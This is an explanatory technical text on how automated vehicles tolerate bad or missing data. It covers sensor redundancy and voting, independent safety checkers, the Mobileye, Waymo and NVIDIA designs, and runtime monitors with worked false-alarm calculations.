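In late January 2022, the dashboard screens of some Mazdas around Seattle kept restarting, and their radios got stuck on one public radio station. Mazda found that the station, which broadcast small images along with its digital sound, had sent some image files without an extension, the ending such as ".jpg" that indicates a file's type. Cars from model years 2014 to 2017 with older software could not handle these files. Owners could still drive, but many lost navigation and Bluetooth. Mazda offered to replace the damaged units for free.

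The unit that processed the radio station's artwork also ran the navigation, so a fault in the artwork disabled the navigation. Few engineers would have thought to list the artwork in a dependency inventory, since no driving function uses it. The same broadcast reached every susceptible car tuned to the station.

Software can guard against bad files by checking the size and contents of every file it receives instead of relying on the file's name. It can then decode the file in a separate process, so that a crash there doesn't affect anything else, and discard any file that causes trouble. Otherwise, a unit that stores a bad file and reloads it at every start cannot recover by restarting.

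Files in the right format need checks too. If a weather provider switches its rainfall figures from millimetres to inches, software built for millimetres will treat two inches of rain, a heavy 51 millimetres, as a light shower of 2 millimetres. A rule that accepts any figure between 0 and 500 would not catch the error. Comparing the figure with a second provider's, or with readings from the cars' own rain sensors, would probably expose it.

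### Messages from other vehicles

Some vehicles carry short-range radios that broadcast their position, speed, direction and braking, typically ten times a second. The messages travel directly between vehicles, so they can still arrive when the mobile network is down. They can also warn a driver or a driving system about a car hidden round a corner.

The sender signs each message digitally and attaches a certificate from an approved authority. The certificate shows that an approved device sent the message but, as with signed training data, the content can still be false. If a reflected satellite signal shifts a car's estimated position 3 metres to one side, the car may broadcast a validly signed message that it is in the next lane. Someone who tampers with the sensors feeding the radio can also get false data signed.

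The number of vehicles reporting the same thing is weaker evidence than it seems. Each car changes certificates often so that people can't track it. Under the system designed for the United States, a car can hold about 20 certificates that are valid at the same time, so one dishonest sender could pose as about 20 vehicles.

A receiving car therefore needs several filters. Suppose a message reports a stopped car 80 metres ahead in the same lane. The software can:

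- check the signature, and whether the authority has revoked the certificate;
- discard the message if it is more than, say, half a second old;
- check that the position is on a road and within radio range;
- compare it with the sender's previous messages, since a car at 30 metres a second moves only 3 metres between them and cannot jump 40;
- compare it with the receiving car's own sensors, which may have a clear view of an empty lane.

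Comparing the messages with the car's own sensor data is the strongest check, but the car can't do this when another vehicle or a building blocks the view, which is when the messages are most useful.

Even rare errors add up. A car surrounded by 50 others, each sending ten messages a second, receives 1.8 million messages an hour. If one in a million is a false emergency warning, the car gets about two an hour. Waiting for three consecutive messages that agree would remove most isolated errors. It would also delay the car's response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 6 metres, and it would not catch a faulty satellite receiver that repeats the same wrong position.

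The car can still act on an unconfirmed warning if it limits its response. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second but only 52 from 25. Slowing to 25 early therefore shortens the stop by 23 metres if the hazard is real, and a false warning delays the trip by a few seconds. Hard braking could cause a rear-end collision, so the software should require stronger evidence before doing it.

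Messages that would make a car drive less cautiously need stricter treatment than those that call for caution. Most vehicles on the road have no radio for sending such messages, so receiving none from a side street does not mean that the street is empty. But accepting every message that calls for caution is also risky, because an attacker could use false warnings to stop traffic. In 2018 Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues showed in simulation that one vehicle sending false data to an experimental traffic-signal control system could cause severe congestion.

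Cars can report a sender whose messages repeatedly fail these checks, and the authority can then revoke the sender's certificates. Other cars will keep accepting the sender's signature until they receive the updated list of revoked certificates, usually over a network connection.

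## Choosing an architecture that tolerates the loss of a source

A car's *architecture* is the way its sensors, models, computers and connections fit together. It largely determines what the car can still do when a camera fails or a map is out of date. Every common pattern protects against some source failures but requires extra money or computing time, and most can create a new problem.

### Duplicate sensors

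The simplest pattern is to fit two or three of the same sensor. If a connector breaks or a chip burns out, a spare is available, and engineers need no new software to interpret its data. They do need a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses one in 1,000 real obstacles, falsely reports an obstacle on one in 1,000 clear stretches of road, and makes errors independently of the others.

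| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Missed obstacles | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two of three sensors | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330,000 |

With two sensors, the designer has to accept more false braking or more missed obstacles. A third sensor reduces both. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) modelled different combinations of three sensors and three computers. It favoured two-out-of-three voting for the sensors and the computers, because plain parallel duplicates cannot check their own input.

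Voting helps detect faults but does not make a set of sensors last longer. If sensors fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, a two-out-of-three set works on average for only five-sixths as long as a single sensor, because it loses its majority at the second failure.

If one of the three sensors stops sending data and the software still requires two votes, both remaining sensors have to detect the obstacle. The car then misses 1 obstacle in 500, twice as many as with a single sensor. The software therefore has to detect the loss and change the voting rule.

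Duplicates also do little against anything that affects every copy, such as low sun or a bug in the sensor's own software.

### Different sensors and separate channels

Using different kinds of sensor protects against some of these shared failures. For example, glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar. This is more expensive than duplicating the same sensor because each kind needs its own calibration, software and training data.

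Possenti and colleagues point out that robust fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. If one model fuses all the sensors, a car might drive for weeks with a failing lidar because the cameras compensate, and then lose the cameras to glare. Designers therefore need a separate way to diagnose each sensor.

Another option is to give each sensor or group of sensors its own *channel*, a complete chain of software that looks for every relevant object without using the other channels' results. The safety method behind BMW's Level 3 system shows how this works. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car has stopped partly in the lane ahead. The system is allowed to fail to react at most once in 2 million such encounters, which is too many to stage on a test track.

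One design uses separate camera, lidar and radar channels. Each channel tracks objects and checks whether the car is still at a safe distance from them, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request it. If the channels fail independently, the design tolerates each one missing a stopped car about once in 2,450 encounters, which is few enough encounters to test.

As in their pedestrian example, a shared cause could undo this. The calculation also leaves out errors in estimating the lane's position. If all three channels use the same estimate, one error in it could make them all place the stopped car outside the lane.

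BMW also can't build each channel to a lower standard just because the channels are separate. ISO 26262 allows this only if each channel meets the original safety requirement on its own, and a channel that sometimes misses a car doesn't meet it.

### A complex driver and a simple checker

The voting channels in this example are deliberately crude and ignore comfort. In the production system, a *comfort channel* that fuses all the sensors does the ordinary driving. If the car violates safety limits calculated from at least two of the individual sensor channels, the system switches to a safe fallback path.

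This is a version of the *Simplex* pattern, in which a simple function monitors a complex one and takes control if necessary. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares three related designs. The first uses three redundant units. The second runs a full-featured path alongside a reduced safety path, and only the safety path has to meet ISO 26262's highest integrity level. The third keeps a fallback path in *cold standby*, meaning it does not run until the car needs it. Cold standby saves power, but a car on a motorway travels 30 metres for each second the path takes to start. Engineers also have to test the path regularly, because a fault in software that isn't running can go unnoticed.

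A checker for the car at the wet junction could be simple. At 14 metres a second, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 27 metres to stop. If lidar detects something solid in the car's path 27 metres ahead and the main software isn't braking, the checker brakes.

The checker's data matters more than its simplicity. If it reads the same object list as the main software and a pedestrian is missing from that list, it will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) identifies which data the two can share. A checker that guards against missed obstacles can use the main software's lane detection without weakening its guarantee if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. But the guarantee then covers only missed obstacles, so the car may still crash if the detected lane is wrong.

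The checker can also cause harm by intervening when it should not. If it checks the path ten times a second and wrongly rejects a safe path once in a million checks, each car makes a false emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make 360 false stops a day.

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) recommends a predictable, transparent checker and a design with no single point of failure. It also recommends that the designs of the checker and the main software be coherent with each other. For example, if the checker assumes braking of only 4 metres per second squared, it will calculate a stopping distance of 32 metres and could interrupt a stop that the main software has under control. But a shared assumption can be wrong. If both assume 5 and the road is icy, both will brake too late.

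### Substitutes on board and checks on incoming data

The usual backup for an outside service is something stored in the car, such as a map of the surrounding streets, a recent list of road closures or a rule for crossing junctions when the traffic lights are out. The backup must not depend on the service it replaces. For example, a list of safe stopping places is no use in a network outage if the car downloads it only when it has to stop.

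Stored data costs little but goes out of date. A stored list of road closures with start and end times still covers tonight's planned roadworks after the connection drops, but not a crash that closes a lane ten minutes later. When stored data works well as a substitute, the loss of the live source can also go unnoticed, so the car needs to record that it is using stored data and how old the data is.

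Engineers can also put a *validating layer* between the sources and the functions that use them. This software converts incoming data to common units, checks its age and format, and passes it on with a note of its quality. If a weather provider switches from millimetres to inches, the team only has to change one converter instead of every function that uses rainfall. The layer handles late or badly formatted data well, but it will pass on a wrong value that looks normal.

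Since every function depends on the layer, one bug in it can affect all of them. Missing data needs particular care, because if the layer replaces a missing weather report with "no alert", the functions cannot tell that the report is missing.

Checks also take time. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, warn that encrypting and authenticating every message can overload a car's smaller computers and delay urgent messages past their deadlines. They describe a method that adjusts protection to how critical each message is. In experiments with data from a Chevrolet Camaro, the method met every safety-critical deadline.

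### Removing sources that add little

A designer can also reduce dependence by using fewer sources. Ranjbar and colleagues note that large numbers of sensors, interfaces and software components make hidden dependencies and unexpected interactions more likely. Removing sources also leaves the team with fewer to calibrate, update and investigate.

Electrek reports that Waymo's sixth-generation system has 42% fewer sensors than the previous one. Waymo cut the number of cameras from 29 to 13 and lidars from five to four, and the new system has six radars. Waymo says its new 17-megapixel cameras let it cover the surroundings with fewer cameras. According to Waymo (2024), the sensors still have overlapping fields of view all around the car.

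Fewer cameras can make each one more important. If 29 cameras shared a full circle equally with no overlap, losing one would leave a gap of about 12 degrees. With 13 cameras, the gap would be about 28 degrees. Waymo's gaps would be smaller because its cameras' views overlap and its layout includes other sensors, but a team that removes cameras needs to repeat this calculation for its own layout.

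A team can sometimes remove data without removing the sensor. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which randomly deleting 30% of redundant background lidar points only slightly reduced performance. They suggest that heavily overlapping camera and lidar data is less necessary in clear weather. A car could process less of this data in clear weather and return to all of it in rain, if it detects the rain in time.

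A small effect on the average score is a poor reason to remove a source completely, because the source may matter mainly in certain conditions, as the radar does in heavy spray.

### Four designs and five losses

The table compares four designs, each with cameras, lidar, radar, a detailed map and a mobile connection. In the designs with separate channels, one channel uses cameras and the other uses radar and lidar, and the car brakes if either detects an obstacle in its path. The checker has its own forward radar, computer and power supply. It uses no map, network or trained model, and it can only brake. The entries are judgements about typical versions of each design.

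| Loss | One fused model | Fused model trained with missing sensors | Separate channels | Separate channels and a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera blinded | Detection weakens; no traffic-light colours | Detection weakens less; no colours | The other channel still detects objects; no colours | As with separate channels, plus emergency braking |
| Lidar silently wrong | Any object may be misplaced or missed | Little better | Cameras can detect missed objects; more false braking | Also brakes for objects ahead that both channels miss |
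| Map outdated | Car may follow the old map | Same, unless training also included missing and wrong maps | Same, if the channels share a map | Brakes for a barrier, but not for an empty closed lane |
| Network lost | Still detects objects; no remote help or updates | Same | Same | Same, and the checker still works |
| Faulty labels in training | Model learns the error | Model learns the error | Helps only if the channels' labels have different errors | Brakes for solid objects, but cannot correct a misread signal |

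When a camera is blinded, a fused model copes better if it was trained to work without cameras, as tests by Essl and colleagues showed. But it skips a camera only if the software detects the failure, so an undetected white image could still do harm. With separate channels, the white image cannot affect the radar-lidar channel, and the checker can still brake if that channel also misses something. None of the designs can read an ordinary traffic light without a camera, so the car has to stop unless it has another source, such as a transmitter at the junction.

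If the lidar sends bad data without reporting a fault, a single model mixes that data with the good camera data. Training the model with missing sensors hardly helps, because the lidar is still sending data. With separate channels, the cameras can still detect a pedestrian that the lidar misses, but the car will also brake for objects that exist only in the lidar data. The checker's radar adds protection directly ahead, but the checker cannot stop this false braking because it cannot release the brakes. The checker also doesn't help when the lidar places a cyclist too far to one side.

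When the map is outdated, a fused model may still rely more on it than on its sensors, because the two usually agreed in training. Hiding sensors during training doesn't change this. Training with missing maps helps when there is no map, but the model learns to handle a conflict by training with wrong maps. Two channels that share a map can make the same mistake. The checker would stop the car before it hit a concrete barrier, but its radar might show the empty lane behind a row of widely spaced cones as clear.

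**If the network is lost**, all four designs can still detect objects because they do so on board, and the checker needs no connection either. They do lose remote assistance, updates on new road closures and instructions from the operator. The outcome depends on what the car has stored and whether it can end the trip alone, which is a separate design decision.

**Faulty labels in training.** Both fused models learn errors in the training labels, since removing a sensor from a training example leaves its label unchanged. Separate channels help if different teams labelled their data under different instructions, but not if developers drew boxes round objects in the lidar data and copied the boxes onto the camera images. The checker has no trained model, so it can brake for a person in a wheelchair even if the labels left out wheelchairs, provided its radar detects the person. It cannot detect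 when the main software misclassifies a flashing yellow light as a steady one.

Separate channels with a checker tolerate the widest range of source losses, but the developer has to build and maintain two full perception systems and a third set of hardware. This architecture can also detect less than a fused model in good conditions, because keeping the channels apart discards weak evidence that a fused model could combine.

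### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving technology to carmakers, advocates separate channels. In 2018 its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argued in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that fusing sensors is good for comfort but bad for safety. Mobileye's design has a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel, and each builds a complete model of the surroundings. Within each channel, Mobileye also uses more than one method for each critical task. For example, it finds vehicles both by recognising their appearance in one image and by triangulating between several cameras.

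According to Mobileye, the probability that the system misses a critical object is the product of the probabilities that each of its two channels misses it. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that this reduces the data needed to validate the system from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

Mobileye's main published evidence is that it has built development vehicles that drive on cameras alone and others that drive on radar and lidar alone. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a separate fleet of each. These vehicles show that either channel can perceive enough to drive, which BEVFusion's cameras could not do without lidar, but not that the two channels make their mistakes at different times.

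The claimed saving depends on the channels' errors being independent. If each channel makes a serious error in one hour out of 10,000 and the errors are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.01, this happens about once in a million hours.

The channels share several things that could cause such a correlation. The same company develops both, and its engineers may share assumptions about what pedestrians do. The test fleets may have driven the same roads, and the two models may have learned from labels made under the same instructions. Mobileye also applies the same safety rules to both channels' results, so a wrong assumption in those rules affects the whole car. *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, MacSurfer's copy of a 2018 Ars Technica article, objected that the channels' failures are not independent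 and reported Koopman's scepticism.

Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues support the objection. They trained pairs of networks on separate data and found that the networks' errors on handwritten letters were most strongly correlated where the networks were most confident. The correlation was at least 0.96 on the most confident half of the letters. The networks probably made few errors there, and some of the letters may have been illegible or mislabelled, but the result is a reason not to treat two confident answers as proof.

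Training networks to make different mistakes reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving each network a different view worked better. Even the lowest correlation found was estimated to reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most, while Mobileye claims a factor of thousands.

Those were small networks, and real cameras and lidars differ more than two views of a digit. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the camera and lidar detectors missed the same nearby object much less often than either detector missed one. Separate channels therefore reduce missed objects substantially, but Mobileye has not published the paired error data that would justify multiplying the two channels' miss probabilities.

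Mobileye also says that a car can keep driving safely after one channel fails. That is plausible for avoiding other vehicles, but a car that has lost its cameras still has to deal with traffic lights. Adding another source of traffic-light data can also cause errors. The same Ars Technica article reports that a Mobileye demonstration car drove through a red light in Jerusalem. Mobileye said that a television crew's equipment had interfered with a transponder on the light, and that the car followed the transponder although its camera had detected red.

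### Waymo's fused model and validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that combines its sensors early, using one encoder to fuse camera, lidar and radar data over time. A second, slower model uses camera images to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a *decoder*, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

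A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent and explains that it tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is partly AI, so it is harder to verify than a stopping-distance formula but can assess more complicated situations.

Waymo has not published how independent the layer's data is, or whether the layer has its own perception software, training data or computer. In the 2025 description, the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, and the fused model's list of objects supports the safety checks. If the layer relies on that list, it could approve a path through an object that the fused model missed.

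Waymo evaluates its driving software with a simulator and the *Critic*, an AI system that looks for bad driving. Both also come from the same foundation model as the driving software. Waymo warns that without a rigorous Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Sharing a model could bring back part of that risk, because if the foundation model represents a situation badly, the simulator might not generate it and the Critic might not flag it.

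Waymo's best evidence is its reported record of less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence that a fused design can work well overall, but it can't be used to determine how often the checker caught an error or whether the two failed together. The closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered in late 2026 also show that a description of such a layer doesn't establish what it covers. It is unclear from accounts of that recall whether the layer was meant to detect closures.

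Waymo and Mobileye also think about sensors differently. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov described cameras, lidar and radar as "not backups to each other", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He meant that they are more useful in combination. Yet Waymo presents lidar and radar in its sixth-generation system as the backup when a camera's view is limited. Sensors can complement each other in some tasks and serve as backups in others.

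### NVIDIA's two software stacks

The chipmaker NVIDIA separates software instead of sensors. Its DRIVE AV software, which runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has an end-to-end AI system for the main driving and a parallel "classical safety stack". A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief shows sensor data going to both. Safety guardrails, along with signals of anomalies and uncertainty, determine whether the car follows the AI system's plan or a fallback plan.

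NVIDIA argues that the two stacks are independent because they work differently. A conventional module that follows written rules is unlikely to share every mistake of a model that learned from examples. But if both use the same cameras, as the diagram suggests, glare can affect both at once. They may also share calibration, maps and labelled data. NVIDIA's public descriptions don't include figures for how often both are wrong at the same time.

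Building two stacks is expensive. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the work with Mercedes took several thousand people at least five years, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

The AI side may have another shared dependency. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion* explains that developers use NVIDIA's large Alpamayo model as a teacher for smaller models that run in cars, rather than running it there directly. Its errors can therefore pass to all the smaller models.

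### End-to-end and modular systems

A *modular* system divides driving into steps, such as detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. An *end-to-end* system learns the whole task as one. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

The main argument for end-to-end learning is that it can use all the data. In a modular system, the detector might report a parked van to the planner as only a box with a position and a speed of zero, omitting the child's feet visible under it. An end-to-end model can learn to slow down for the feet without an engineer anticipating that case.

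But it is also harder to tell which source a decision needs in an end-to-end system. An engineer who disconnects the map in a modular system can see that the traffic-light detector has lost its search area, whereas the same test in an end-to-end system may show only a slight change in steering. Repeating the test on thousands of scenes gives an estimate of how much the model relies on the map, but that estimate may not hold in snow.

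Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. As Axios notes, Waymo benefits commercially from standards that favour its long testing record, and rapid progress in AI could prove the company wrong. Waymo hasn't published a comparison that would let others check its conclusion.

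Defenders of end-to-end systems can reply that modules are less transparent than they look. Waymo itself found a large collection of specialised models impossible to maintain, and now uses fewer, larger ones. A small change to a modular system's detector can also worsen the performance of a planner that had adapted to the old detector's errors.

Many developers now combine the two approaches. Waymo trains its model end to end but also has it output a list of objects and road features that people and software can inspect. The list only partly explains a decision, because the planner also receives learned features that are not on it. The planner might therefore ignore a listed pedestrian or brake for something the list leaves out.

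Some models also output reasons for their actions in words. Constellation Research, for example, describes Alpamayo as showing its logic. But a stated reason is another output and may not match what caused the action. If the stated reason for stopping is a red light, engineers can test it by changing the light in the recording and checking whether the plan changes.

A checker avoids some of this difficulty because it only has to determine whether the proposed path is safe. An end-to-end model with a checker that has its own sensor would probably tolerate the loss of a source better than a modular system in which every module depends on one camera.

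### Central computers and shared data platforms

Separate channels and checkers also need computers to run on, but carmakers are reducing the number of them. Liotou and colleagues describe a move beyond zonal controllers to a powerful central computer, which makes it easier to combine data and update software remotely.

Centralisation also makes a computer crash more serious. If the central computer crashes, the car can lose both perception channels and the checker, however different their software is, whereas a crash in a small camera computer disables only that camera. If the central computer takes 20 seconds to restart, a car at motorway speed would travel 600 metres in that time. The car therefore needs a second computer with its own power supply and direct connections to some sensors, the steering and the brakes. To save money, this computer can be much less powerful, as long as it can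 bring the car to a safe stop.

Programs on one computer can interfere with each other even when none of them crashes. If a complicated street scene makes the camera model take longer, the lidar model may have to wait for the same processor, and both results will be late. Engineers can reserve part of the processor for safety functions. This wastes capacity when the road is quiet, but it guarantees the checker processor time.

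Developers also centralise data in the office, using a *shared data platform* that stores recordings, labels, calibrations and the software that prepares them, so every team can use the same versions. This makes provenance easier to trace and saves each team from writing its own tools. But if a conversion program shifts every lidar box by half a metre, it can corrupt the training data for both channels and the test data that should reveal the error. A separate team can write the conversion program for the final test data, which duplicates some work but gives the developer a chance to catch the mistake.

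The main computer and its backup should also receive remote updates at different times. If both receive the same faulty library at once, the car loses its fallback when it needs it. The developer can leave the backup on the previous version until the new one has proved reliable on the main computer, and check that the two versions still work together.

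## Detecting bad data while driving and falling back safely

A second perception channel or a backup computer helps only if the car detects the problem in time. Engineers therefore add *runtime monitors*, software that checks data and models while the car is driving. Each alarm needs a response that is safer than driving on as before.

### Five kinds of check

The simplest monitors compare one number with a limit, while the most complex are trained models themselves.

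| Check | How it works | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data age | Rejects data older than a set limit | A busy network delays lidar scans by half a second | A knocked lidar sends misaligned scans on time |
| Range and physics | Rejects values that are impossible, or that changed impossibly fast | The satellite position jumps 40 metres | The position drifts sideways by 10 centimetres a second |
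| Agreement between sources | Compares separate measurements of the same thing | A wheel spins on ice, so its speed no longer matches the satellite speed | Fog hides a stopped car from both camera and lidar |
| Model uncertainty | Measures how unsure a model is, or how far several models differ | Five models disagree about a shape at dusk | All five learned from labels that left out the same kind of vehicle |
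| Unfamiliar input | Compares the scene with the training data | A lorry is lying on its side | The detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary street |

A limit on data age has to allow for normal delays. If a lidar sends a scan every 0.1 seconds, a limit of 0.15 seconds raises an alarm whenever one scan is lost. A limit of 0.25 seconds allows for one lost scan, but a car at 30 metres a second can travel 7.5 metres on old data. Possenti and colleagues also recommend checking the order of the frames, which can reveal missing or repeated ones.

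Ranjbar and colleagues suggest an alert when a jump in position would require more acceleration than the car is capable of. As with false satellite signals, a slow drift would escape this check, and the drift in the table would take the car out of its lane after eight seconds. They also suggest comparing positions from different satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo, which exposes an attacker unless they imitate all of the systems. Comparing sources also misses larger errors when one source is imprecise, as with the camera and radar measuring an object 50 metres away.

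Software can apply similar rules to what a model reports. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor that does this in a driving simulator. Its rule required a camera model to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The model failed silently in 31 of 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one run, glare made the model lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it was tracking had vanished. If the model had never detected the pedestrian, the monitor would have had nothing to track.

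In the two failures that the monitor missed, the model confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against this, but applying it requires knowing what the object really is, and a car on the road would need another source for that information.

A model's confidence scores are a poor guide to what it has missed, because an undetected object may have no score. Developers can instead train several models and compare their answers, or run one model several times with random parts switched off. Both methods take more computing time. For smaller computers, Ranjbar and colleagues recommend *evidential* learning, which trains one model to estimate its own uncertainty.

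*Out-of-distribution detection* checks for inputs unlike the training data. One method measures how far a scene's features are from those of the nearest training examples. Another trains a network to compress and rebuild normal sensor data, then raises an alarm when the network rebuilds a new scene badly. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a powerful network may rebuild even a strange scene well enough to avoid triggering the alarm.

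*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines two of these approaches. One monitor compares perception models of different designs, and the other checks for new objects or unfamiliar behaviour. Both worked in a first evaluation, but the evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately. It did not test whether the car would switch to its fallback automatically.

### Monitors that look for missed objects

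How familiar the data is doesn't reliably indicate whether a detector will fail. A detector may work perfectly on a street with unusual murals and miss a pedestrian on a street like thousands in its training set. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor to predict whether a detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model.

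The test used everyday photographs, not driving data. The detector found 64.3% of the people across all the images. The monitor was then set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector found everyone. In the images that remained, the detector found 84.5% of the people, compared with only about 65% when three older out-of-distribution methods were used instead. The monitor's advantage was smaller in rain, snow and fog, at 71.4% compared with 67% to 68% for the older methods. A car also cannot simply discard a rejected image, because it still has to decide what to do on the road.

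Results from driving data are weaker. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor for a lidar detector on nuScenes. The monitor was meant to flag frames in which the detector had missed at least one road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side. About 15% of the test frames contained such a miss. When the monitor caught half of these frames, it also flagged 24% of the frames without a miss. When it caught 95%, it flagged 76% of the frames without a miss.

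About 27% of the alarms were real at the first setting, but only 18% were at the second, barely better than picking frames at random. At two frames a second, even the first setting gives a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not a safety mechanism on its own. A simpler monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that are easy to detect.

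Many missed objects don't affect the car's driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or steer, and a falsely detected object by how much speed the car would lose. In two driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for being critical. A monitor that ignored such errors could raise fewer alarms, but it would have to judge which errors matter without knowing the objects' true positions.

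### Thirty-six false alarms for one fault

As with the detector for closed lanes, most of a monitor's alarms can be false if real faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, and a monitor that catches every fault checks for it once a second. It raises a false alarm in one check out of a million:

10,000 hours × 3,600 checks an hour × 0.000001 = 36 false alarms

Only one alarm in 37 is real.

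To have no more than one false alarm per fault, the monitor could be wrong only once in 36 million checks. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 108 million independent checks without a false alarm, or 30,000 hours of driving.

The published tests fall far short of this. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs. If each run represented a minute of driving, that would allow about two false alarms an hour. Ranjbar and colleagues describe a monitor for attacks on a car's internal network that detected over 80% of many kinds of attack, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. If it checked ten sequences of messages a second, a rate of 1% would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

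### Waiting for another alarm

As with warnings from other vehicles, the car can wait for several alarms in a row before it responds. If false alarms are independent, two in a row occur only once in a trillion pairs of checks. Waiting delays the response by one second, during which a car on a motorway travels 30 metres.

But the cause of a false alarm, such as low sun, is often still there a second later. The last two columns of this table assume that 36 separate false alarms begin for every real fault, and that each has a 50% or 90% chance of continuing at the next check.

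| Alarms required | Added delay | Distance at 30 m/s | False alarms per fault if independent | If 50% continue | If 90% continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 in a row | 1 second | 30 m | 0.00004 | 18 | 32 |
| 3 in a row | 2 seconds | 60 m | Almost none | 9 | 29 |

To get below one false alarm per fault, the car would have to wait for seven alarms in a row if half of false alarms continue from one check to the next, and it would travel another 180 metres while waiting. If 90% continue, it would have to wait for 36 in a row and would travel more than a kilometre. Checking ten times a second would shorten the time between alarms, but successive checks would also be more likely to give the same result.

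Yatbaz and colleagues found that using several frames helped only a little. Using four frames over 1.5 seconds instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate from 82% to 76% at the setting that caught 95% of frames with a miss.

Waiting for three alarms in a row can also hide real faults, such as a loose connector that cuts out for only one second at a time. Possenti and colleagues distinguish permanent, intermittent and transient faults, and a monitor can tell them apart by also counting alarms over a whole trip. Ten short interruptions in an hour are a reason to send the car to a garage, even if none lasted long enough to make the car stop.

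A more flexible method keeps a running total that rises when the car's predictions of other vehicles' movements are worse than usual and falls when they are normal. The software raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so one very bad prediction can count as much as several slightly bad ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) detects unfamiliar scenes this way, treating the task as *change-point detection*.

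Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. In the ideal case, where errors are independent and engineers know what a fault looks like, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Going from one false alarm in a million checks to one in 100 million would lengthen the delay by about a third. Real driving is harder because prediction errors can stay high for a while at a busy junction even when nothing is wrong. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) therefore models normal errors as switching between modes that can each persist. The method can check a two-second prediction only after two seconds, once the other vehicles have moved.

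### What the car does next

The mildest response to bad data is to keep driving with a substitute, such as dead reckoning in a tunnel, up to a set time or distance.

If the substitute is less capable, the car can slow down. Suppose fog reduces the distance at which the car can detect a stopped vehicle to 60 metres. With a half-second delay before braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres a second needs 105 metres to stop. At 22 metres a second (about 80 kilometres an hour), it needs just under 60 metres. But a car driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic may be hit from behind.

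The car can also narrow its operational design domain. After losing its radar, for example, it might stay off motorways and drive only in dry weather. Such a *degraded mode* is safe only if the car can still detect when conditions fall outside its new limits, so it must recognise rain without the radar. The car should also receive good data for a period, perhaps 30 seconds, before it returns to normal driving. Otherwise, an intermittent fault could make it speed up and slow down repeatedly.

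If none of these measures is enough, the car has to hand over to a person or reach a minimal risk condition.

### Handing over to a person

| Level of automation | Who takes over | Time for the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Up to Level 2 | The driver, who must already be supervising | None guaranteed |
| Level 3 | The driver, when the system asks | Normally at least 10 seconds under UN Regulation 157 |
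| Levels 4 and 5 | Nobody has to; the car stops itself if necessary | None needed, as the car cannot count on help |

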